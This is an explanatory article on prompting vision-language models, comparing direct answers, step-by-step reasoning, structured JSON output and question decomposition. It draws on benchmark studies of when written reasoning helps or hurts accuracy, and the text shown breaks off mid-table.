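# Step-by-step and structured-output prompting for questions about images

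## Three ways to ask a model about an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. A user can ask for a reply in three ways. In direct answering, the user asks for the answer alone. In step-by-step prompting, also known as chain-of-thought, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. For structured output, the user asks the model to fill in a small form with named slots for the objects in question, the relation between them and the answer. The same model can answer the same question about the same photograph differently under the three requests.

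### How an image becomes tokens

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. An image has to be converted to the same form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the common method, in which a visual encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder then mixes information between the patches, so the vector for a patch showing part of a cup also contains some information about the desk around it.

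These vectors must then be converted into a form the language model can use. LLaVA, an early open model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix to convert image features into vectors of the same length as the word vectors. In the newer Qwen3-VL family of open models, a small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL then enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

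An image takes up a lot of that context. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 1024-by-1024-pixel image is divided into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and counts as 1,229 tokens. Anthropic counts one token for each 28-by-28-pixel block, so the same image uses 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens. It shrinks images that would exceed 1,568 or 4,784 tokens, depending on the model.

Then the writing starts. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the context and repeats. Vo writes the probability of a whole text t₁, …, tₙ, given the visual tokens v, as a product:

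P(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the image and every token before it, so the image and everything the model has already written stay available throughout. In ordinary generation, a model can write "wait, that is wrong" after a bad sentence, but it can't delete the sentence, which stays in the context and continues to influence later tokens.

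### One question, three prompts

A photograph shows an open laptop and a cup on a desk, and someone asks a model, "Is the cup behind the laptop?" The question is trivial for a person, but it is harder for a model than asking whether the cup is to the left, because left and right are visible in the flat picture, while "behind" requires depth. Most vision-language models struggle with depth and with objects that partly hide one another, according to a survey by Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They attribute part of this difficulty to the visual encoders, whose training mainly rewards matching pictures to words and gives much less weight to three-dimensional geometry.

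The question is also ambiguous because a laptop has its own front. If the laptop faces away from the camera, a cup near the lens is behind it relative to the laptop's own front, but in front of it from the photographer's point of view. Liu and colleagues call these the intrinsic and extrinsic frames of reference. All three prompts below resolve the ambiguity with the same sentence, so they differ only in the kind of reply requested.

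The direct-answering prompt reads:

> Look at the image. "Behind" means farther from the camera. Is the cup behind the laptop? Reply with one word, Yes or No, and write nothing else.

A plausible output is "Yes". The model has to find both objects, compare their depth and match the result to the question in the computation that produces that one word. If the answer is wrong, the output doesn't show where the error occurred.

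The step-by-step prompt changes the last instruction:

> Look at the image. "Behind" means farther from the camera. Is the cup behind the laptop? Let's think step by step. Write your reasoning first, then end with a line that reads "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

The model might write, "The laptop stands open in the middle of the desk. The cup is to its right. The edge of the screen hides part of the cup's handle, so the screen is closer to the camera. The cup is behind the laptop. Answer: Yes". Everything before "Answer:" is the rationale. Its fourth sentence is a written relation, a statement of how the two objects are placed relative to each other. That sentence is already in the context when the model generates the word after "Answer:", so "Yes" follows from the text alone. The whole rationale takes up well under a hundred tokens, while the image takes up a thousand or more.

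The third prompt specifies a schema, meaning a list of the fields that the output must contain, their order and their allowed values. It asks for JSON, a plain-text format for named values:

> Look at the image. "Behind" means farther from the camera. Is the cup behind the laptop? Return a JSON object with these four fields, in this order. "object_a": the first object named in the question. "object_b": the second object named in the question. "relation": where object A is relative to object B, one of "in front of", "behind" or "same depth". "answer": "Yes" or "No".

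A plausible output is:

```
{"object_a": "cup", "object_b": "laptop", "relation": "behind", "answer": "Yes"}
```

The first two fields copy words from the question. Only "relation" needs the image. It gives the same judgement as the fourth sentence of the rationale above, but leaves out the supporting remark about the handle. The order of the fields matters because the model writes from left to right. If "answer" came first, the model would answer before writing the relation, which would be direct answering with an explanation added.

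Researchers word these requests in various ways. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, ask for the answer "directly" in one condition and for an "internal monologue" followed by the answer in the other. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, gives the model a question with two lettered options. In the direct condition, Zhang appends "Answer: (" to the question and checks which letter the model gives the higher probability. In the step-by-step condition, the model first writes up to 512 tokens after "Let's think step by step." Zhang then reads off the letter in the same way, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the text between the question and the answer.

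### Notation

Jin and colleagues have a compact notation for this. Let M be the model, I the image or images, q the question and p the wording of the prompt around it. Direct answering is then

a = M(I, p, q)

where a is the answer. Step-by-step prompting is

(r, a) = M(I, p, q)

where r is the rationale; the wording p of course differs between the two. The schema prompt fits the second line as well, with the fields that precede the answer playing the part of r.

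Under direct answering, the model draws its answer from P(a | I, p, q). Under step-by-step prompting, it first draws a rationale from P(r | I, p, q) and then an answer from P(a | I, p, q, r). By the token-by-token rule, the rationale becomes an input to the answer once the model has generated it. The image I is still an input too, and only experiments can show how much the answer depends on the image and how much on the text, because the formula doesn't specify this.

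Many newer models have learned to write long reasoning before they answer, and closed models often keep that reasoning hidden. A one-word reply from such a model can follow hundreds of unseen tokens. In one of Zhang's examples, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 196 hidden reasoning tokens before it gave an option letter. Direct answering therefore means here that no intermediate text is visible, though the model may have produced some.

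### A short history

Step-by-step prompting began with text, and the early scores given here come from models much weaker than current ones. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put eight worked examples before a question, each with its reasoning written out. This more than doubled the scores of the largest models at the time on a set of school mathematics problems. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the examples were not strictly necessary. Its method was to add the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write, and then feed that text back to it with a request for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic test but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a test of everyday knowledge.

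The extension to images began later in 2022, with language models that could not see and worked from captions instead. *DDCoT* (2023) reports that asking GPT-3 for rationales in this way scored 75.17%, only slightly above the 74.04% for answers alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, trained small models to write rationales and fed them image features directly. Structured output has a separate origin in computer vision, the scene graph. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) defines it as a set of objects V and a set of labelled relations E ⊆ V × R × V, where R lists the kinds of relation; the desk photograph would contribute the triple (cup, behind, laptop). Older systems extracted the graph with dedicated software and used rules to reason over it, while later prompts had the vision-language model write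 the graph itself. From 2024 on, developers also began training models to reason by default, starting with text models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 and soon moving to images. The Qwen Team released Qwen3-VL in both "thinking" and "non-thinking" variants, so users now choose between steps and a direct answer partly by choosing a model.

### Two opposed expectations

The argument for steps is that they break a hard judgement into easier ones. Wei and colleagues argue that a model that writes intermediate steps can use more computation on problems that need it. They also checked whether the extra length alone explained the gain. Accuracy stayed about the same as without any reasoning when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. The gain therefore depended on the content of the steps and on their coming before the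 answer. In the desk example, "Which object hides part of the other?" should be easier to get right than "Is the cup behind the laptop?", and the second answer should follow from the first.

In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues found very small gains or outright losses on arithmetic problems that take a single step. It isn't clear whether the judgement about the cup takes one step or several. It can be described as a chain of steps, as in the plausible rationale above, but people don't seem to go through such a chain when they look at a desk. If the model's visual features already contain the answer, the steps only put into words something the model could have used directly.

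Steps might instead lower accuracy, because each one adds a chance of error. Suppose a rationale contains five statements, each correct 95% of the time, and any false statement spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the model is right in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of cases, which is worse than a direct answer with 80% accuracy. The concern is fair, although this calculation overstates the risk, since some false statements do no harm and a model sometimes corrects itself.

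In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained a small text-only model on school science questions, many of which came with a picture the model could not see. It scored 81.63% when it gave only the answer and 69.32% when it wrote a rationale first. When asked whether two magnets would attract or repel, the model wrote falsely that the south pole of one was closest to the south pole of the other, and logically concluded from this that they would repel. The researchers sampled 50 errors and found invented statements of this kind in 56% of them.

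The drop of twelve points overstates the harm of writing the rationale first. The same model fell almost as far, to 69.68%, when it gave the answer first, and a rationale written after the answer can't lead the model to a wrong one. Some of the loss must have come from training a small model to produce both at once. When one model wrote the rationale and another gave the answer, accuracy was 78.57%, only three points below the answer-only model. Adding image features raised it to 85.31% and corrected 60.7% of the invented statements. That is encouraging for step-by-step prompting but doesn't prove its value, because the answer-only model, at 81.63%, had no image features.

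Zhang finds that once an open model with 2 to 38 billion parameters has written down a spatial relation, its answer mostly follows that text rather than the image, even though current models still have access to the image and could in principle check the text against it. Whether steps help such a model therefore depends on whether it writes the correct relation, such as "behind", and draws the right conclusion from it more often than it answers correctly without writing anything first.

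## Deciding whether a question needs intermediate steps

The kind of question affects how often a model writes a correct relation and how often it answers correctly without writing one. Several groups have compared direct answering with step-by-step prompting across many kinds of questions. Before writing a prompt, a reader can use their results to make a first guess about whether a question needs intermediate steps. Most of the models they tested are at least a generation behind current ones.

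### Mathematics gains, counting loses

The broadest comparison comes from Jin and colleagues, who gave their two prompts to 14 ordinary models on twelve tasks. They classed six of the tasks as perception and six as reasoning, and drew the questions from existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), usually 200 per task. These are the average changes they report for six of the tasks:

| Task | What a question asks for | Change with steps, in points |
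|---|---|---|
| Object counting | the number of different items in a scene | −4.8 |
| Visual grounding | the coordinates of a box around "pink shirt" | −4.6 |
| Knowledge | a famous man associated with the sport in the photograph | −3.3 |
| Science | a probability, worked out from a table of baseball hits | +2.9 |
| Several images | a comparison across images | +4.9 |
| Mathematics | the value of x in a geometric figure | +6.1 |

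One of their mathematics examples helps explain the gain. A figure shows four angles, labelled x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2, that together form a straight line. Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked 168 when it had to answer immediately. When it worked in steps, it copied the four labels, wrote x/6 + x/4 + x/3 + x/2 = 180, simplified the left side to 15x/12 and got the correct answer, 144. The labels are easy to read, so nearly all the work is algebra, which a model can do in text once it has copied them.

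Counting is different. In another example, with nine objects in the scene, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed a purple bicycle, a yellow car, a blue scooter and four more cars before answering "7". It counted its list correctly, but the list was two objects short. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra steps are unnecessary or even distracting in perception tasks, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

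For questions about several images, researchers have observed that models tend to describe each image in turn and then reason from the descriptions, using the rationale as notes.

The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Each average comes from a few hundred questions at most, and all 14 models answered the same ones, so the difference between gains of 2.9 and 4.9 may be due to chance. The direction of the three gains is more certain, because almost every model improved on those tasks.

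In two further tasks, logic puzzles and algorithm puzzles, larger models tended to gain from steps, while smaller ones often gained little or lost accuracy. Steps can still lead a large model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise get right. One puzzle shows a hexagon with the numbers 6, 4, 7, 1 and 9 and asks for the missing sixth. GPT-4o gave the correct answer, 3, when it answered directly. The rule is presumably that 6 + 4, 9 + 1 and 7 + 3 all make ten. With steps, it read all five numbers correctly and tried sums of opposite numbers, sums of three and averages. It settled on 6 but then gave 8 as its final answer.

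Jin and colleagues also had OpenAI's o4-mini break each mathematics and logic problem into sub-questions, some of which needed the figure ("are these triangles similar?") and some of which were pure text ("solve this equation"). Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual sub-questions than on the textual ones, and their visual scores better predicted their scores on the whole problems. So even where steps help, models are weaker at reading the figure, and steps help because so much of the remaining work can be done in text.

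### Spatial questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen benchmarks of multiple-choice spatial questions, the same kind of question as the one about the cup and the laptop. Some questions concern planar relations in a single photograph, and others concern depth, several views of one scene, or the point of view of an object in the picture. Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by about three points on average.

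Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by three points, from 62.68% with direct answers to 59.68% with steps. It did worse with steps on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. The largest loss was on the three-dimensional part of CV-Bench, where accuracy fell from 83.78% to 76.09%. The questions there are about depth and distance, and are the most similar to "Is the cup behind the laptop?" Accuracy on the two-dimensional part fell by only 1.25 points. The two benchmarks on which steps helped, by 1.73 and 0.60 points, were among the harder ones, with direct answers right only 55% and 27% of the time.

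Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write long reasoning seems to have undone most of the harm that steps did to it, without making steps better than a direct answer. Kancheti and colleagues tested eight models that other groups had trained this way. Seven scored below the 62.68% that the original model reached with direct answers, though two of the seven missed it by less than 0.2 points. Six of the eight beat the 59.68% that the original reached with steps. Six of the eight also scored higher, by 0.13 to 1.84 points, when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Of the other two, GThinker's score fell sharply under that prompt because it could not keep to the format.

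Asking for steps made little difference to closed models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini gained half a point or less, GPT-5 lost 0.65 points and GPT-5-nano lost 1.23. The GPT-5 models may have produced hidden reasoning before their direct answers, which would shrink any difference. Another explanation, from Kancheti and colleagues, is that shorter rationales leave less room for invented detail. GPT-5-mini's rationales were about 350 characters long, while those of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking were about 3,600 and often repetitive. This is still a guess, because the two models differ in many ways besides rationale length.

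To see where the invented detail comes from, the same researchers replaced every image with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.41% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% of the time when it used intermediate steps. The eight reasoning-trained models chose it between 5.55% and 47.73% of the time. One of them, ViGoRL, was asked where a cave was in relation to some trees. It wrote that the cave entrance was "clearly situated at the bottom of the image", below the trees, and supplied coordinates. The model apparently relied on the fact that caves are usually below trees. Jin and colleagues saw a similar failure to abstain when they masked the decisive part of an image.

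The grey-image test is good evidence that a rationale can describe things that are not there. It is weaker evidence that models look more carefully when they answer directly, because a model that always chose "Cannot determine" would score 100%. Without that option, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than guessing on grey images under either prompt. Seven of the eight reasoning-trained models scored a few points above chance, so they must have picked up clues from the wording of the questions and options. Vision-G1, the only reasoning-trained model that had beaten the original on real images, also scored highest on grey images, at 44.46%. Part of its lead on real images may therefore not come from using the images.

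### Images that are hard to read

Medical images are an extreme case, because the decisive detail may be a faint shadow that only a specialist would notice. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, compared the two prompts on five medical benchmarks with seven models. Steps lowered the average of every model:

| Model | Type | Direct (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
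| Qwen3-VL-8B | open, general | 62.43 | 59.10 |
| InternVL3-8B | open, general | 63.17 | 58.19 |
| Lingshu-7B | open, medical | 70.41 | 61.87 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | open, medical | 76.42 | 62.09 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | closed | 72.13 | 67.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed | 50.47 | 46.22 |
| Grok-4-fast | closed | 58.41 | 57.02 |

Direct answering did better in 34 of the 35 comparisons behind these averages, and in the other one the difference was less than a tenth of a point. The drop was largest for the two models with medical training, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be its main cause.

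Wu and colleagues call their explanation the "medical perception bottleneck". They divide the rationale r into a description d of what is in the image and the reasoning s that follows from it. In the notation introduced above,

P(r | I, p, q) = P(d | I, p, q) · P(s | I, p, q, d)

When a model describes an image before answering, a vague or wrong phrase in the description, such as "no visible lesion", can cause errors in all the reasoning that follows. A direct answer skips the description, so it doesn't depend on wording that is less detailed than the model's visual information.

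If this is right, a worse image should lower accuracy more with steps than with direct answers, and help with looking should raise it more. The researchers blurred the images of one benchmark by increasing amounts, and accuracy fell much more steeply with steps. On another benchmark, SLAKE, they gave four models the coordinates of a box around the relevant region and a description of the image written by a stronger model. With both kinds of help, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 71.91% to 84.35% on direct answers and from 66.16% to 84.45% with steps. Two other models showed the same pattern. Hulu-Med gained 14.61 points with steps but stayed more than ten points below its accuracy on direct answers. Wrong boxes and wrong descriptions severely lowered accuracy with steps.

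These results support the idea that the main difficulty was perceiving the image, but they give no reason to prefer step-by-step prompting once a model has had help with that. In the three models that caught up, step-by-step prompting scored only 0.1 to 0.2 points higher, which is effectively a tie. A good description may also nearly contain the answer, leaving little to reason about.

Wu and colleagues also removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Accuracy with steps fell further than accuracy with direct answers, which stayed fairly high. This does not favour direct answering, because a model that keeps its score without an image is guessing from the question, which Wu and colleagues call "pseudo-robustness". Some of the advantage of direct answers on real medical images may come from the same kind of guessing.

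### Faces and other things that words describe badly

People also do worse at some visual tasks when they put what they see into words. In a 1990 experiment, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a face and asked some of them to describe it. Those who described the face were worse at recognising it afterwards. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. The usual explanation is that recognition depends on how the parts of a face are arranged, while a description lists individual features such as brown eyes, a wide nose and short hair. The effect doesn't appear with logical problems or with things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken sentence.

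Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, asked whether tasks that people do worse when they verbalise are also tasks that models do worse with steps. For the face task they generated 500 problems. Each one showed a face and asked which of five other pictures was of the same person. All the faces in a problem shared the same race, gender, age group, eye colour, hair length, hair colour and hair type, so an ordinary description would fit every one of them. All six models did worse with steps:

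| Model | Direct (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.0 | 29.6 |
| InternVL2 Llama3 76B | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Guessing would give 20%, and the two open models scored below that because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person. Their results are therefore weak evidence, and the larger model's drop could easily be chance. The better evidence comes from the four closed models, three of which lost between 11 and 15 points, far more than the models in Jin and colleagues' study lost on any perception task. Such drops are expected on a task designed so that words can't separate the right picture from the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only three points, perhaps because the task was easy for it.

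A second image task gave a different result. Each image shows two rectangles representing cups of different widths, one partly full. The task is to work out how much water the other cup needs for both to start spilling at the same angle. People do better at this when they imagine tilting the cups than when they reason in words. Five models scored between 35% and 42% with direct answers, where chance is 25%, and adding intermediate steps made no statistically significant difference for any of them. With only 100 problems, the test could have missed a modest effect. Liu, Geng and colleagues argue that reasoning in words keeps people from using their feel for tilting cups, and that the models probably never had that feel.

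The same contrast appeared in four tasks without images. Writing out intermediate steps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4% when it judged whether strings of letters followed a hidden pattern, a task people also do better without putting the rule into words. On one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other, steps raised its accuracy from about 53% to 94%, although people do worse at this when they first try to explain how both statements could be true. This may be because most people have no training in formal logic, whereas the model's training data includes a great deal of it.

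Human difficulty is thus a useful warning only if its cause applies to the model too. Used this way, it has some value. In 50 comparisons, Liu, Geng and colleagues found that intermediate steps reduced performance significantly more often, and by larger amounts, than in an earlier survey of 378 comparisons chosen without this guide.

### Puzzles where reasoning helps

Törtei, Dahou and colleagues (2025) found in *VisRes Bench* that steps can be useful even for some questions that depend on careful looking. Their benchmark contains about 19,000 picture puzzles on three levels, each with four options. On Level 1, part of a photograph is missing or covered, and the model must find the piece or the complete picture that matches. Level 2 shows a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing. A single property, such as colour or the number of objects, follows a rule along each row, and the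 model must choose the photograph that completes the last row. On Level 3, several properties follow rules at once.

They compared three open models with their "thinking" mode on and off. GPT-5 appears in the comparison at low and high reasoning effort, never with reasoning off:

| Model | Reasoning | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | off → on | 23.16 → 28.17 | 24.08 → 37.18 | 23.50 → 26.31 |
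| Qwen3-VL-30B | off → on | 23.60 → 31.20 | 28.25 → 46.75 | 24.00 → 31.36 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | off → on | 23.91 → 29.22 | 26.68 → 39.15 | 25.23 → 25.17 |
| GPT-5 | low → high | 31.43 → 32.61 | 47.01 → 49.79 | 32.89 → 34.39 |

Every score rose except MiMo-VL's on Level 3. The gains of 12 to 19 points on Level 2 are larger than any average gain that Jin and colleagues report for step-by-step prompting. Intermediate steps help here because a model has to note the colour or count in eight photographs, find the rule and apply it. A model that answers directly has to do all of this while computing a single letter.

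The Level 1 results are harder to reconcile with the other studies, since Level 1 tests little besides perception. Part of the explanation is that the open models scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing when they answered without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly lower their scores. Liu, Geng and colleagues also noticed in their own experiments that steps can lower accuracy only if direct answers are reasonably good. With reasoning, the models scored around 30%, which is still very poor on tasks where people reach about 90%. Törtei and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning does little for low-level perception.

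The Level 2 results also depend on how well the model can see each property. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about single photographs from the grids, it correctly named the colour 97.6% of the time, the count 94.2% and the direction an object was facing 49.6%. In the simplest puzzles, where all photographs in a row share the same value, it solved 96% when the property was colour, 61% when it was count and 22% when it was direction. The rule is equally simple in all three cases, but reasoning about a row doesn't help when the model can't tell which way the objects are facing.

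Two further tests support this. When the researchers replaced the photographs with written descriptions ("3 blue globes"), GPT-5 solved 85% of the Level 2 puzzles, compared with about 50% from the images. Raising the image size from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side improved GPT-5's accuracy by 11.3, 6.2 and 8.4 points on the three levels, while going from low to high reasoning effort had added only 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5 points. If a model is failing on small details, a higher-resolution image is probably a better first remedy than more reasoning.

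### Seeing or combining

Most of these results fit a simple rule: intermediate steps are worth trying when the hard part of a question is combining details that are easy to see. If the details themselves are hard to see, a direct answer is the better first choice.

A little arithmetic shows why. Let v be the probability that the model describes the relevant parts of the image correctly, c the probability that it then reaches the right answer from a correct description, and a the accuracy of its direct answers. If a wrong description always leads to a wrong answer, steps help when

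v · c > a

For the angles on the straight line, v might be 0.95 and c 0.9, while a is perhaps 0.5. Steps win easily. For the cup and the laptop, the relevant description is "the cup is behind the laptop", which already answers the question. Unless writing somehow improves the model's sight, v is about the same as a, and multiplying it by c can only leave it equal or make it smaller. (These numbers are invented, and real models sometimes get the right answer from a wrong description, but the comparison holds in outline.)

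One way to apply the rule is to imagine describing the image to a clever friend who can't see it. If the friend would need pencil and paper even with an accurate description, the hard part is combining the details, and the model should probably write steps. If the description would already contain the answer, as with the cup, a shadow on an X-ray or the position of the pink shirt, the hard part is seeing. If no description would help, as with five similar faces, steps are likely to make the model's answers much less accurate.

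Some questions don't sort so neatly:

- **Counting.** A person counts a crowded scene by looking at one object after another, which is neither a single glance nor reasoning about known facts. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) reports that models fall further behind people on tasks that take people longer, counting among them. One might expect a written list to help, as it would help a person. In the results of Jin and colleagues it didn't, and the list of seven objects out of nine suggests why: each entry still depends on the model having noticed the object.
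- **Knowledge questions.** Naming a famous player of the sport in a photograph looks like combining, since the model must recognise tennis and then think of a tennis player. But recalling a name isn't a calculation, and models did 3.3 points worse when they wrote steps first.
- **Puzzles given to small models.** Logic puzzles are all about combining, yet small models often lost accuracy on them with steps. For these models c itself is low.
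- **Questions that the model mostly gets wrong.** When direct answers are close to guessing, steps have little to spoil, and the Level 1 puzzles show that they can help a little even when the task is pure seeing.

Whether steps help with the same questions can also depend on the model. Kancheti and colleagues found that steps lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on CV-Bench and BLINK, two benchmarks of visual perception. Wu and colleagues found that steps helped the newer Qwen3-VL on both. Anyone who classed these questions as "seeing" because of the older result would have chosen the worse prompt for the newer model. The two groups used different prompts, however, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

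## Splitting a question into sub-questions

A step-by-step prompt leaves the choice of steps to the model. In question decomposition, a person or a model first breaks the question into smaller ones, and the vision-language model answers those before the main question. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) gives the example "Is the object to the left of the red chair made of wood?" The model has to find the red chair, find the object to its left, and check whether that object is wooden. Each sub-question adds a chance of error, so splitting helps only if the sub-questions are sufficiently easier than the whole question.

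### Who asks and who answers

Decomposition involves writing sub-questions, answering them, and using the answers to reply to the main question. *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jang, Heo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of InstructBLIP, an older open model, for each step. The first version sees the image and the main question and writes sub-questions one at a time, instructed to ask about something new each time. The second answers each sub-question without seeing the main question. The third receives the main question and all the sub-questions with their answers, along with the advice "If it's not useful, just ignore it."

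The model that writes the sub-questions doesn't have to see the image. In *D-CoDe* (2025), a system for questions about videos, a text-only language model writes them from the wording of the main question. The model that can see the video answers each one separately, then receives those answers together with the original question and the video. *PDA* (2026), a defence against images that someone has altered to fool a model, also uses a text-only model to write three to five sub-questions. For a noodle dish, these might be whether thin strands are visible and whether there is broth. The prompt specifies independent sub-questions, so that one wrong answer doesn't affect the others. Independent sub-questions suit a list of checks, but they can't work for the red chair, because the model has to find the chair before it can look to the left of it.

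Some sub-questions are not about the image. Whether a car in a photograph can fit seven people depends on which model it is and how many people that model seats. In *PixSearch*, Kim, Tao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 split such questions and decide whether each part needed a search, to create training data for a system that can search for information.

For the cup and the laptop, the final prompt might read:

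> Look at the image. "Behind" means farther from the camera. An earlier answer about this image, which may be wrong, was that the laptop hides part of the cup. Is the cup behind the laptop? Reply with one word, Yes or No.

This version keeps the image attached, so the model can still check the earlier answer against it. Other methods remove the image and rely on the text alone. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on generated questions about two values in a chart, such as their sum. The model read the two values in one call, then worked out the answer from them in a second call without the image. Across five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by 11.6 to 25.0 points over a direct answer. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 65.6% to 90.6%.

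The same model reached only 66.7% with a single prompt that put the values first but asked it to output only the final answer, so the benefit seems to come from writing the values down. This doesn't require two calls. After fine-tuning, all five models did even better when they wrote the values and the answer in one response.

These questions were ideal for splitting because a chart value is usually legible and the calculation is separate from the reading. Ordinary questions leave less room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also checked 443 chart questions written by people for cases where a model could read the values and solve the problem separately but failed when asked the whole question directly. They found 20 such cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11 for Molmo2-O-7B, each less than 5% of the questions.

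### Splitting only when the model is unsure

*Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA* (Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the method, calls the model that writes the sub-question the "decomposer" and the model that answers the "recomposer". The decomposer sees examples of questions paired with sub-questions, such as "is the banana ripe enough to eat?" with "is the banana yellow?", and then writes one sub-question for a new question. The recomposer answers the sub-question from the image, then answers the main question with the sub-question and its answer placed before it as context.

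Khan and colleagues first gave models sub-questions and answers written by people, which raised the accuracy of the larger of two BLIP-2 models from 79.1% to 89.8%. Accuracy was only 83.9% when the model answered the same sub-questions itself and 84.1% when it received them without answers, so its own answers added nothing. The wording of the sub-questions probably gave hints, because a text-only model's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 75.2% when it received them without answers. A user who hasn't looked at the image can't supply such hints.

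The results of Jang and colleagues also depended on the quality of the sub-answers. Accuracy was 85.53% without their method, 86.84% with sub-answers from the model and 91.23% with correct ones. In one example, the model wrongly said that a pancake was missing a piece, which made the final answer wrong. When the sub-answers were correct, the first one raised accuracy from 85.08% to 89.47% on a sample of the questions, and all the others together added about two points.

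To measure the effect of sub-questions written by models, Khan and colleagues defined two rates:

- error correction rate = wrong direct answers that become right ÷ all wrong direct answers
- error induction rate = right direct answers that become wrong ÷ all right direct answers

If e is the share of direct answers that are wrong, C the correction rate and D the induction rate, splitting every question changes accuracy by

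e · C − (1 − e) · D

On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that often require outside knowledge, the larger BLIP-2 model acted as both decomposer and recomposer. About 47% of its direct answers were wrong. Splitting the questions corrected 14.13% of these wrong answers but made 26.36% of the right ones wrong. Overall, accuracy fell by about seven percentage points (0.47 × 14.13 − 0.53 × 26.36 ≈ −7.3).

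Khan and colleagues therefore split a question only when the model gave its first answer a low probability. On A-OKVQA, this model did best when they split the 25% of questions whose first answers had the lowest probability, which raised accuracy from 53.36% to 55.28%. They chose this threshold using the same questions on which they measured the gain, so a user who has to set it in advance should expect a smaller gain.

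The same study reports much larger gains on medical images, but these are weak evidence about ordinary use. On one set of radiology questions, accuracy rose by 25 points when the model split 99% of them. Only 5% of its direct answers had been right, so a second attempt could replace very few correct answers with wrong ones.

The problem persists in newer models. On 2,500 ordinary chart questions, Wang and colleagues compared direct answers from Qwen3.5-9B with answers from a prompt to note the relevant values and then calculate. The second prompt corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right ones wrong, so accuracy fell from 86.68% to 71.40%. They then kept the direct answer unless the two prompts gave different valid answers, which happened on 693 questions. For those, they used a version of the model trained to look at the image and choose between the two answers. This kept 125 of the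 corrections, made 6 right answers wrong and raised accuracy to 91.44%. A model that judged the two answers without this training, and with access to the written reasoning, reached 88.44%.

Disagreement between two prompts is a useful signal when a model's probabilities are unavailable. Checking for it takes more computation than Khan and colleagues' method, because the model must answer every question with both prompts.

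### Good and bad sub-questions

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that the sub-questions were good. Khan and colleagues also tested whether BLIP-2 could tell if a caption described an image, a task where guessing scores 50%. The larger BLIP-2 model scored 46.5% alone and about 69% with sub-questions from a decomposer with only 250 million parameters. Many of those sub-questions were gibberish, and most of the larger decomposers, which wrote better English, added less than one point, so the improvement didn't come from dividing the question sensibly.

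Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore judged the sub-questions themselves, using three criteria:

- **Non-repetition.** A sub-question shouldn't repeat the main question or another sub-question. When asked why some men's vests were orange, one model kept asking about orange vests.
- **Relevance.** The answer should help with the main question. The colour of two people's clothes doesn't help to establish how they are related.
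- **Groundedness.** The image or common knowledge should contain the answer. How many seconds remain on a traffic light is relevant to crossing the road safely, but no one can tell if the light shows no number.

They asked five models to split 200 complex questions and had GPT-4V score the results out of 100:

| Model | Non-repetition | Relevance | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
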